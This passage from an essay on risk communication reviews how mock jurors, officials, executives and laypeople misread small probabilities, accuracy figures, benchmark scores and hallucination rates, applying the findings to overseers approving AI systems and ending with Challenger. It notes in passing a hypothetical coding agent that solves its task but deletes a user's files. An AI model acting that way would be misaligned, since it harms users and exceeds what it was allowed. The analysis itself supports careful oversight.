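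Jonathan Koehler's experiments on DNA evidence show that the same mechanism can make people less inclined to act against someone. In *When Are People Persuaded by DNA Match Statistics?* (2001), Koehler told some mock jurors that a suspect who matched a blood stain had a 0.1% chance of matching if the blood was someone else's. He told others that 1 in 1,000 people in Houston would also match. The first group found the match more persuasive evidence of guilt.

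In a city of two million people, 1 in 1,000 is 2,000 people, and a juror can easily imagine that one of them left the blood. The 0.1% version directs attention to the suspect and how unlikely a coincidence would be. The two versions differ in whom they describe as well as in format, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of only changing a percentage to a count.

In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, Koehler and Macchi (2004) propose that people give more weight to an unlikely event when they can easily imagine examples of it. In two experiments with written murder cases, mock jurors took the possibility of a coincidental match more seriously when the description made it easier to imagine other people who would match.

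If the idea applies to AI failures, an overseer would react more strongly to "15,000 of next week's 50 million requests will fail" than to "0.03% of next week's requests will fail". A company seeking approval would then have a reason to report the percentage, while a campaign group would have a reason to report the count.

### Greater alarm and better understanding

The experiment shows only that the wording changed many decisions. The clinicians who saw "20 out of every 100" took the risk more seriously, but we can't conclude from this that they understood it better. Both groups had the same information, and there is no correct answer to whether a 20% chance of violence justifies keeping someone in hospital.

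Testing whether an overseer understands the assistant's failure rate requires questions with right answers, which don't depend on how worrying the rate feels. An overseer who understands the rate can convert it into a number of failures a week and can tell that a competitor's rate of 1 in 6,000 would be lower.

A format that causes more alarm can make people's judgements less accurate. In the side-effect experiments, people already rated their own risk significantly higher than the likelihoods they had read. Where counts raised these ratings further, they moved people further from the stated figure. A format that raises estimates might bring someone who underestimates a risk closer to the truth, but only by luck.

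A format can also change people's opinions of a test without improving their reasoning about it. Students in the trial by Schulz and colleagues found odds harder to understand than natural frequencies, but they judged the same virus test more accurate when its results were given as odds (median rating 8) than as natural frequencies (median rating −12). An overseer might similarly trust an AI monitor more because of the format its developer used to describe it.

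### Telling very small rates apart

For very rare failures, the larger problem may be that people react similarly to rates that differ enormously. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told members of the public how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant, to see whether they could judge how safe different plants were.

*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) reports that the average amount people would pay for insurance didn't vary between risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. The average was also about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. In both comparisons, the highest risk was about 100 times the lowest.

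Each person saw only one of these risks. Almost anyone who saw 1 in 100,000 next to 1 in a million would know which was worse, but either one seems small on its own. Psychologists call this a problem of evaluability, meaning that people can't easily judge a number without something to compare it with.

Kunreuther and colleagues tried comparisons with other risks, such as dying in a car accident, and concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell low probabilities apart. The comparisons that seemed to work described scenarios at different points on the probability scale, so that people could draw on their own feelings about each. Telling readers only that the assistant's failures are rarer than car crashes would therefore probably do little to help them tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million.

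People can underreact to the difference between two risks even when they see them side by side. Sunstein describes a study of road injuries in which people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, although the larger cut is three times as large. The payments were hypothetical, and Sunstein notes that real markets may respond better because some buyers notice differences that most people miss.

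Vivid descriptions seem to make the problem worse. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) asked Harvard law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Each student saw one of two risk levels and either a plain or a gruesome description of the cancer.

| Description | Risk of 1 in a million | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
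|---|---|---|
| Plain | $59 on average (median $25) | $241 on average (median $100) |
| Gruesome | $211 on average (median $200) | $250 on average (median $100) |

With the plain description, a tenfold higher risk raised the average payment about fourfold. With the gruesome description, the same increase raised the average by less than a fifth, and the median fell. The groups were small, with as few as 13 students in one, so the exact amounts are unreliable. But Sunstein and Zeckhauser also cite an experiment that compared nuclear waste, which makes people angry, with radon gas, which mostly doesn't. The difference in outrage affected people's reactions almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

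If an AI developer illustrates a failure with a distressing transcript, overseers may therefore pay less attention to how often the failure happens. But overseers also need to know how bad the failure is, which is harder to judge without the transcript.

At the other extreme, people may treat a very small risk as zero. In one study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. That is 1 in 4 million, or about 1% over 40,000 trips.

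A person may sensibly ignore a tiny risk, but Sunstein argues that regulators should do better because they deal with large populations. A risk of 1 in 500,000 to each of 200 million people means 400 expected cases. For the same reason, an overseer of the invented assistant can't treat 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million as equally negligible.

### Rates below 1 in 10,000

Most of the format experiments used much higher rates than these. The clinicians judged a 20% risk, which is more than 600 times the assistant's failure rate. The COVID-19 experiments covered risks from 0.01% to 20%, but the one that compared the four formats went no lower than 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. The 1-in-X effect may already have been weakening at that rate, and the study suggests that it may shrink as the denominator grows. The finding that "1 in 10" sounds more alarming than "10%" therefore may not hold for "1 in 10 million"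 and "0.00001%".

The side-effect experiments included risks of 0.1% and 0.01%, but people could answer only in whole percentages. Someone who understood a risk of 0.01% had to choose between 0% and 1%, which is 100 times too high, so the answers can't show whether a format helped people understand a risk that small.

Counts may help people imagine cases, but less so at very low rates, when there may be no cases to imagine. In a city of two million, a DNA profile shared by 1 in 1,000 people would match about 2,000 others, but one shared by 1 in a billion would probably match no one else. Similarly, if the assistant's failure rate is 1 in a billion, its overseer has no failures to picture in a typical week.

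The arithmetic behind natural frequencies works for any failure rate, but the counts become unwieldy when failures are rare. Suppose the assistant failed once in a million requests and its monitor still wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100 million requests, the monitor would catch 90 of the 100 failures and raise about a million false alarms, so roughly 1 flag in 11,000 would be real. The virus problem used a base rate of 1% and numbers no larger than 1,000. It is unknown whether people would do as well with numbers in the millions, but an overseer who is told that 1 flag in 11,000 is real doesn't need to do the calculation.

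The insurance study by Kunreuther and colleagues is the most relevant because it included risks as low as 1 in 10 million. However, its participants were laypeople valuing insurance, not officials or managers approving a system for millions of users. If overseers reacted the same way, a board shown only a rate of 1 in 10 million would be about as worried as a board shown only 1 in 100,000, although the second board's system would fail 100 times as often.

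## What do readers take from an AI system's accuracy or benchmark score?

Overseers often see an accuracy figure or a benchmark score instead of a failure rate. This score is the share of items in a fixed test set on which a system meets the marking standard. A score of 95% implies a failure rate of 5% only if every wrong answer counts as a failure, in which case a misplaced comma and a deleted database count equally.

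### Two systems that both score 95%

Suppose two AI systems each get 500 of the same 10,000 test requests wrong. System A makes only trivial errors, such as writing a date in the wrong format. System B makes 470 trivial errors and 30 grave ones, such as telling a patient to take ten times the right dose. Suppose also that a trivial error costs $1 to fix and a grave one costs $10,000.

| | System A | System B |
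|---|---|---|
| Score | 95% | 95% |
| Trivial errors | 500 | 470 |
| Grave errors | 0 | 30 |
| Total cost of the errors | $500 | $300,470 |

System B's errors cost about 600 times as much as System A's. At 50 million requests a week, it would make about 150,000 grave errors. (System A's true rate of grave errors may not be zero either. By the rule of three, the test leaves room for up to 15,000 a week.)

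Making System B much safer would barely change its score. If the developer fixed all 30 grave errors, the score would rise from 95% to 95.3%. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, chance can move a 95% score by about 1.4 points either way, so nobody would notice the improvement. If the developer fixed 200 trivial errors instead, the score would rise to 97%, and System B would outscore System A while making as many grave errors as before.

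Some benchmarks wouldn't count serious errors. A coding agent that solves the assigned problem but deletes a user's files in the process would pass a test that checks only the solution.

### Trust in a stated accuracy

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) tested whether people rely on a system less when its stated accuracy is lower. In each version of the experiment, 80 online workers each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants without help got 51% right, no better than guessing. A simple program that weighed the words in each review got 87% right.

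Seeing the program's verdict raised people's accuracy to 62%. Adding a statement that the program was about 87% accurate raised it to 75%.

Lai and Tan then varied the program's stated accuracy while keeping its verdicts the same. Some participants read that the program was 70% accurate, others 60% or 50%. Those shown lower figures followed the program only slightly less often, and even those who read "50%" followed it more than people who saw no figure. On a question with two possible answers, a program that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so a reader who understood the figure should have ignored the verdicts.

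Adding a count to the percentage helped. When the statement explained that 50% meant the program was correct "5 out of 10 times", people followed the program about 10% less, roughly as often as people who saw no figure. They still didn't treat it as a coin toss. Because the count appeared alongside the percentage, the experiment doesn't show that a count alone works better than a percentage alone.

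Lai and Tan also found that people followed the program's verdicts more often when randomly chosen words in each review were highlighted than when none were. If meaningless highlighting makes a program more convincing, even a poor accuracy figure may do the same by suggesting that someone has tested the program.

This experiment is several years old, and its participants were using a program for a few cents per review. An executive approving a system has more at stake and more time to think. But unlike these participants, an executive usually sees the score without being able to compare it with the system's answers.

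### Right 80% of the time or wrong 20%

A developer can report the same result as an accuracy or as an error rate. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, compared the two in an experiment with 175 university students. The students diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue samples. A simulated AI advised them on the first 60 samples, and they worked alone on the last 25.

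One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The AI was actually wrong on 10 of the 60 samples, or 17%. It was wrong on every sample with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and right on all the others. The table shows how often students misjudged the samples the AI got wrong.

| What students read | Errors with the AI's advice | Errors afterwards, working alone |
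|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error works better than emphasising accuracy. The averages differ in that direction, but the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" could easily be due to chance. The only significant difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no information, and only in the second half of the assisted samples.

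The students' own estimates of the AI's error rate also don't fully fit the conclusion. Those who had read "80% correct" estimated that the AI was wrong 35% of the time, compared with 27% among those who had read "20% wrong". Perhaps some of the first group mistakenly entered the accuracy instead of the error rate, which would also explain why their answers varied more. Students who had read neither figure gave the most accurate estimate, 22%, yet they followed the bad advice most often.

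In a second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, Vicente and Matute replaced the figures with a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. While the AI was advising them, people who had read the warning misjudged about 17% of the affected samples, compared with about 30% for those who hadn't, a statistically significant difference. These experiments therefore support giving a warning without a number more than they support choosing one way of writing the number over another. In a third experiment, however, people who had read the warning and had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

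The AI always failed on one kind of sample, but none of the groups learned this, the most useful fact about it. A reader of "80% correct" will probably imagine errors spread evenly across cases. A hospital manager who approved this AI based on its average accuracy would approve a system that is perfect for most patients and wrong every time for the rest.

Earlier experiments disagree on whether an accuracy figure raises or lowers trust. Kim and Song gave people advice on a survival puzzle from an AI described as 80% accurate, as having a 20% error rate, or without any figure. People accepted the advice most readily without a figure, the opposite of what Lai and Tan found. Two papers also disagree on whether the wording mattered in Kim and Song's experiment. Vicente and Matute report that it made no difference, while Hunsicker, König and Langer report that people were more likely to accept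 the advice when they read the accuracy than when they read the error rate (*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*).

The larger disagreement may come partly from what people expected beforehand. Someone who assumes that computers are nearly perfect will find 80% disappointing, while someone who has just discovered that fake hotel reviews are almost impossible to spot may welcome any help.

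### Choosing between systems

An overseer's task is usually to choose a system, and Hunsicker and colleagues tested something closer to that. They asked 468 people, mostly in the UK, to imagine that they were selecting an AI system for medical diagnosis, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. Each person saw three systems:

| System | As accuracy | As error rate | How far people can understand its decisions |
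|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 25% | fully |
| B | 85% | 15% | partly |
| C | 95% | 5% | not at all |

Half of the participants saw accuracy rates and half saw error rates. Both groups also saw the figure as a count out of 100 cases. Hunsicker and colleagues expected the error rates to make people worry more about mistakes and so be more likely to choose an accurate system over an understandable one.

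The best estimate is that error rates raised the odds of preferring a more accurate system by about 23%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from a 12% reduction to a 72% increase, so a sizeable effect is still possible.

Wording did affect people's opinions of the system they chose. On a five-point scale, those who had read accuracies rated its competence 0.17 points higher and their trust in it 0.18 points higher. These differences are small, but they matter if an overseer's trust later determines how closely anyone monitors the system.

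The study's design may have limited the effect of wording on which system people chose. With three systems side by side, anyone can see that C makes the fewest errors, whichever version they read. A board usually has only one system to consider and must decide whether 95% is good enough, so its impression of the system's competence may determine its decision.

The system's purpose had a clearer effect. The odds of preferring accuracy were nearly twice as high for medical diagnosis as for hiring or credit scoring. Participants who expected to have to justify their decision also leaned towards accuracy, but this result appeared in some analyses and not in others, depending on whose answers they included, and Hunsicker and colleagues decline to interpret it.

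The lowest error rate in this experiment was 5%, far above the rates at which serious AI failures occur. Wording could matter more for rare failures, because a reader can easily treat accuracies of 99.9% and 99.99% as the same. The corresponding error rates are 0.1% and 0.01%, so the first system fails ten times as often.

### A good score in one task and trust in another

A benchmark tests only some abilities, but a high score may raise readers' expectations of everything the system does. The closest evidence is from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), in which 240 participants used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI's accuracy was different in each task.

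People carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task into the next. If someone finished a task believing the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate, they started the next one with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational. Some carry-over seems reasonable to me only if skill in one task predicts skill in another, and the participants had no way to know whether it did.

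They also revised their beliefs only about half as far as the evidence justified. Suppose a person believes an AI is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get eight of ten answers right. They then see ten more answers, of which five are right. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate should be 13 out of 20, or 65%. A person who moved half as far would only come down to 72.5%.

These participants saw the AI's answers rather than a score, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how people read scores in board papers. If executives and regulators behave the same way, a model's high mathematics score could make them more confident that it will work well as a customer-service agent, and early reports of failures would reduce that confidence too little.

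### Choosing a model in Amsterdam

In interviews for *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026), officials described what they make of benchmark scores. The 18 interviewees worked for the City of Amsterdam and included managers, policymakers and data scientists. Any of them might help select a language model, depending on the project.

Most of what the interviewees saw on public leaderboards meant little to them, and they struggled to connect a score with what the model would do in their own project. Even technical staff didn't know standard benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and had trouble judging the numbers. Samson and colleagues give the example of a policymaker who learns that a model scores 88% on MMLU and must decide whether it can draft letters to citizens. The policymaker can't tell what the 88% measures or whether it is a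 good score.

A number that people can't interpret can still influence them. The interviewees said that raw scores would incline them to pick the highest-scoring model over others that might work equally well in practice and suit the city's values better. They were predicting their own behavior, which nobody observed. The team also used the interviews to design the city's own model overview, which replaces raw scores with simple ratings, so it had some reason to look for faults in leaderboards. Still, the interviewees were real officials describing their own job, and such evidence is rare in this field.

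Picking the top scorer is riskier when developers choose the test conditions. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort" (Fortune, 2026). Effort is a setting that controls how much computing a model spends on a task. A customer who runs the model at a lower setting may not get the published score.

Taking the maximum also favours lucky results. Suppose a model is equally accurate at five effort settings, and each measurement has a standard error of one percentage point. If the errors are independent, the best of the five scores will be about 1.2 points too high on average. That could change which model ranks first.

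Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model acknowledges when it can't answer. An advisory board of nine Amsterdam city experts said they could accept a model failing to answer if it was honest about its limits. Samson and colleagues tested more than 30 models and found that those with the most correct answers were not necessarily the best at indicating when they could not answer.

### A "hallucination rate" of 59%

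Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a measure of this kind of honesty called the "hallucination rate". Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59% at maximum effort. An executive could easily misread this as meaning that 59% of the model's answers are false.

The real definition, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions, is

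hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. The 59% therefore means that when GPT-6.2 Astra didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time instead of declining or answering in part. To get the share of all questions that it answered wrongly, a reader also needs its accuracy:

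wrong answers as a share of all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy below only that of Claude Fable 5.2. The older Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68% in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the benchmark. If the ranking includes that model, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy is at least about 68%, and its wrong answers make up at most

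0.59 × (1 − 0.68) ≈ 19% of all questions

That is less than a third of the headline figure. As a share of the questions it tried to answer, the figure is at most about 22%.

The hallucination rate can also rank models in the wrong order for a reader who wants few false answers. The table compares GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 and an invented model that answers far fewer questions correctly but declines to answer more often. The figures for Fable 5.1 follow from its accuracy of 68% and its score of 46 on the benchmark's main index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

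| Model | Accuracy | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | at least 68% | 59% | at most 19% | at most 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | about 24% |
| Invented model | 20% | 40% | 32% | 62% |

The invented model has the lowest hallucination rate but gives the most wrong answers. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis lists for the original benchmark is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

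The measure works better for comparing models with similar accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. Since the share of questions not answered correctly also shrank, wrong answers fell by at least 45%. An executive who heard that the new model gave about half as many wrong answers would have been roughly right.

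For a company whose staff will act on any answer the model gives, wrong answers as a share of all questions is a more useful figure than the hallucination rate, which measures only how far the model can be trusted to decline a question when it lacks the answer. Neither figure separates trivial errors from serious ones. The benchmark covers health, law and the humanities, and its index deducts the same amount for a wrong answer in any of them.

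## Do executives and officials read risk figures as other people do?

Unlike the volunteers in most risk-communication experiments, officials and executives make decisions for a living, often have expert staff, and may have to answer for the result. Professional experience doesn't guarantee that people will resist the effects of wording, since the wording of a violence risk changed many forensic clinicians' decisions. A few researchers have tested officials directly, on aid programmes, schools, local services and climate forecasts. None of the studies reported here gave an official or a company director an AI failure rate, so they are only indirect evidence about people who oversee AI, and the evidence on executives is especially thin.

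### How far a test should move a belief

Suppose an executive expects the invented assistant to fail on 10 of every 10,000 requests, and is as confident as if they had seen that result in a test of 10,000 requests. A new test finds 3 failures in 10,000. Pooling the two gives 13 failures in 20,000, or 6.5 in 10,000. Had the new test found 300 failures in a million, pooling would give 310 in 1,010,000, or about 3.1 in 10,000. Both tests found the same failure rate, but the larger one should change the executive's estimate much more.

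Statisticians write the revision as

new belief = old belief + k × (test result − old belief)

k = variance of old belief / (variance of old belief + variance of test result)

where a larger variance means more uncertainty. Here k is 0.5 for the small test and 0.99 for the large one.

Variance neglect means giving too little weight to an estimate's precision when revising a belief. A person who does this uses values of k that are too similar for precise and imprecise estimates. If the executive used 0.75 for both tests, they would expect about 24,000 failures a week after either one, but the evidence supports about 32,500 after the small test and 15,300 after the large one.

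### Aid officials and researchers

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) looked for variance neglect among people who work on aid programmes. They recruited at workshops where the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank bring officials and researchers together to plan evaluations. Only 162 of the 526 eligible attendees completed the survey, mostly because interviews had to fit into breaks. Vivalt and Coville also interviewed past attendees by video and approached people at the two banks' headquarters. Their tables list 400 people, including slightly more workshop participants than the 162 reported. About a fifth of the 400 were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were split almost evenly between aid agency staff and researchers.

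Participants considered programmes meant to raise school enrolment from 90%. They used sliders to divide probability among possible effects, from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 10. They then saw the results of two hypothetical studies and set the sliders again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the person had expected, and whether they came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none.

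Participants became too confident. Vivalt and Coville simulated what a typical participant would believe after six studies. Their 95% range for the effect would be 2.2 percentage points wide, compared with 3.2 points for someone who started with the same belief and followed Bayes' rule. They would also expect an effect of 4.5 points instead of 4.1, because participants gave more weight to good news than to bad.

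The 31% comes from a model fitted to very noisy answers. Only 55% of the values of k were between 0 and 1. The other participants moved away from the new evidence or overshot it. Vivalt and Coville also directly compared people who saw wide intervals with people who saw narrow ones, and found a statistically significant difference only when they left out the participants who had moved away from the evidence or overshot it.

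The intervals did affect people's decisions. In another part of the survey, 308 participants divided real money among cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choice would be carried out. Those who saw wide intervals around the cash-transfer results gave cash transfers 8.4 percentage points less, against an average share of 36.4%, and gave research 5.7 points more. An overseer who sees a wide interval might also ask for more testing, even if they underestimate how uncertain the failure rate is.

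Policymakers, aid staff, researchers and a comparison group of online workers showed no significant differences in bias, though with only about 80 policymakers, the study could have missed a moderate difference. But policymakers expected larger effects beforehand than researchers did and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. Someone this certain will learn little from a new test, even if they reason perfectly from what they already believe.

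### Sample sizes and confidence intervals

In a follow-up experiment, Vivalt and Coville gave 877 online workers 100 tokens each to spend on study results that could help them guess a programme's effect. The workers said how much they would pay for results of varying precision. Sometimes they saw the precision as a 95% confidence interval and sometimes as the equivalent sample size.

| How the precision appeared | Price of the most precise result | Price of the least precise result | Difference |
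|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 tokens | 17.4 tokens | 22% |
| Sample size | 25.9 tokens | 14.6 tokens | 44% |
| Ideal price, by Bayes' rule | 39.8 tokens | 4.9 tokens | 88% |

Seeing sample sizes brought people closer to the ideal, but still only about halfway. The workers also paid more for a 99% interval than for the equivalent 95% interval, although the two contain the same information. They may have assumed that a higher percentage meant a better study.

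When failures are rare, a large sample can falsely reassure overseers unless they also see the number of failures, which affects the precision of the estimate more than the sample size does.

Two studies of American officials differ on how much sample size matters to them. For *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) emailed about 228,000 local government employees and got 1,713 responses. The response rate was only 0.7%, so it is hard to know how typical the respondents were. Most were lower-level managers or frontline staff. They compared invented programmes, each described by 15 features in a table, and chose which, if any, to recommend. Raising the sample size from 20 people to 5,000 increased the chance of a recommendation by only 3.2 percentage points. Changing the programme's effect from none to large increased it by 28 points.

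Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, found a stronger preference for large studies among 2,079 state and local education officials, who chose which of two studies of charter schools would be more useful for a decision. Officials were 10.9 percentage points more likely to choose a study if it had 2,000 students rather than 500. Overall, they had no clear preference for experiments over studies that simply compared pupils at different schools, although officials who scored higher on a test of scientific reasoning did favour experiments.

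The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that Nakajima's officials saw only the studies' designs, not their results. Spohn and colleagues showed officials both, and a large effect made them rate the evaluation itself as sounder. Officials may know that a larger sample is better but give sample size little thought once they see an impressive result. If overseers do the same, a very low failure rate could make a weak test look rigorous.

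Spohn and colleagues found that officials were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they read the effect as a percentage change rather than a change in percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's serious-flag rate was 53% lower than its predecessor's, or 0.07 percentage points lower. Both figures are correct, but the 53% would probably impress these officials more.

### When the impact is ten times as large

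An overseer also has to respond to the size of a problem. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested how well US federal officials do this. They invited 1,469 staff, many of them senior, who work with evidence about programmes, and 191 took part.

Each official read about six invented programmes and gave the highest cost at which each would be worth funding. The descriptions stated how many people a programme reached, what it achieved and how long the effects lasted. Multiplying these gives its impact. For example, suppose a programme reaches a million people and persuades an extra 10% of them to click on an advertisement for a health group. If 1% of those who click go on to join for a year, the impact is

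1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 person-years

A company estimating the harm from an AI system would similarly multiply the number of requests by the failure rate and by the share of failures that hurt someone.

Toma and Bell measured elasticity, the percentage change in an official's valuation of a programme for each 1% change in its impact. At an elasticity of 1, officials would value a programme with ten times the impact ten times as much. Their elasticity was 0.33, so they valued such a programme only about twice as much.

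Two decision aids helped. One showed two versions of the same programme side by side. The other calculated the annual cost per person helped, using only numbers the official already had. Together they raised the elasticity by 0.20. Estimated separately, the side-by-side display raised it by 0.26 and the calculator by 0.20.

| Group | Elasticity | Increase in valuation when impact rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
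| Public, without an aid | 0.21 | 1.6 times |
| Public, with an aid | 0.42 | 2.6 times |
| Officials, without an aid | 0.33 | 2.1 times |
| Officials, with an aid | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
| Fully proportional response | 1 | 10 times |

Officials were more sensitive to impact than the 500 members of the public who did a similar task, but their responses were still far from proportional. They responded even less to the number of people reached, with an elasticity of 0.24. If overseers responded to the number of AI failures in the same way, they would see 150,000 serious failures a week as less than twice as bad as 15,000.

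An elasticity below 1 can be reasonable, since an official may have a limited budget or may see value in launching a programme whatever its size. But the calculator changed officials' answers without giving them new facts, which suggests that part of the problem was that the arithmetic was hard. The side-by-side result is harder to interpret, because showing officials two versions of one programme also hints that the difference should matter.

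It is unclear whether experience helps. Toma and Bell report that officials with more experience of such decisions were more sensitive to impact. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, which summarizes the same research, reports no correlation between sensitivity to impact and experience of evaluation.

### Climate negotiators and their prior beliefs

Officials at the 2015 Paris climate conference (COP21) gave new evidence less weight than students did. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers at the conference. More than half were active negotiators, including eight heads of delegations. The policymakers estimated the probability that global warming by 2100 would fall into each of four ranges, such as 2–3°C. They then saw forecasts from 30 climate models for one path of future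 emissions and gave new probabilities for that path.

About 19% adopted the forecasts almost exactly and 61% moved towards them, but 18% didn't change their probabilities at all. On average, the policymakers' new answers stayed closer to their original beliefs than to the forecasts. European MBA students who were role-playing climate negotiators started with similar beliefs and moved further. (The published version of the study counts 113 students, while an earlier draft counts 140.)

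The policymakers were more confident in their original answers, which may explain part of the difference. Negotiators may also have avoided answers that conflicted with their country's position. Others may have doubted that the world would follow the stated emissions path, and so answered a different question from the one Bosetti and colleagues asked. An executive with a product to launch may have similar reasons not to accept a test result openly, even after understanding it.

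Only 18% of participants gave four initial probabilities that added up to 100%, and the published study found no significant difference between policymakers and students in how well their probabilities added up.

The format of the forecasts affected only the policymakers. Some people saw a box covering the middle 90% of the forecasts, some also saw dots for the outliers, and others saw a dot for every model. Showing a dot for every model brought policymakers' estimates closer to the forecasts for three of the four temperature ranges but made no significant difference to students' estimates. A company that tested its risk chart only on students could therefore miss an effect on officials.

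Nakajima's officials also relied heavily on what they already believed. They predicted how much charter schools in one city would raise mathematics scores, then received either an estimate from researchers, an estimate from other officials or no information. They gave about 35% weight to the researchers' estimate and 25% to the other officials'. The two estimates had confidence intervals of almost the same width, so stated precision can't explain the difference.

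Six weeks later, the weight officials gave the researchers' estimate had fallen to 7%. Among officials who had also read a short, plain explanation of how the researchers reached it, the weight was still 20%. The explanation hadn't made the estimate more persuasive at first, but it seems to have made the effect last. It didn't significantly change how highly these officials ranked charter schools among their policy priorities.

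Briscese and List (2024) found that policymakers who had been too optimistic about a programme revised their views after seeing the evidence, but then wanted fewer experiments. The American public's support for policy experiments stayed high after disappointing results. If executives react as these policymakers did, an unwelcome failure rate from one test could make them less willing to run another.

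### Managers and the size of a loss

The best-known work on executives, March and Shapira's *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), reviewed studies of how managers think about risk. It concluded that managers are "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability and pay more attention to how large a loss could be. Managers also focus on critical performance targets and distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling.

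A manager who thinks mainly about whether a system meets its target might overlook large differences between failure rates. Suppose a company allows the invented assistant up to 5 serious failures in 10,000 requests. Versions with 4.9 and 0.5 serious failures per 10,000 requests would both pass, although the first would fail almost ten times as often.

Later work provides little direct evidence on how executives read small probabilities. *Managerial risk-taking*, a study in Madras, found no significant difference between managers, MBA students and other employees in their willingness to take risks, which is different from understanding a probability. Chicago Booth's *The Business of Managing Decisions* argues that a vivid outcome, such as a car crash, brings the same picture to mind whether its chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and that executives may react to the picture rather than to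 the probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser's arsenic experiment is consistent with this, but its participants were law students.

A manager can reasonably give little weight to a probability estimate, because it may be badly wrong and the manager may have no way to check it.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he attributes the higher figures to working engineers and the lower figures to NASA's management. He points out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

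Past failures supported the higher estimates. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. With special care, the rate might fall below 1 in 100, but he doubted that 1 in 1,000 was achievable. The shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets, which doubled its risk from rocket failure.

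NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and they relied on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The engineers also disagreed with one another. Engineers at the company that made the shuttle's main engines estimated the engines' failure probability at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated it at 1 in 300. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable, and management again said 1 in 100,000. An executive who saw only these four figures would have had no good way to choose between them.

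Feynman made his own calculation for the engines. They had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously about 16 times, with only three of the failures in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new kind of failure. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is one failure in 500 engine missions, before counting the known faults that NASA hadn't yet fixed. The estimate is crude, but readers can see its denominator and dispute its assumptions.

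Management also treated earlier successes as proof of safety. The shuttle had flown successfully 24 times before the accident, according to the National Research Council. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss are consistent with a risk as high as about 1 in 8. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 by the same rule would take about 300,000 flights without a loss.

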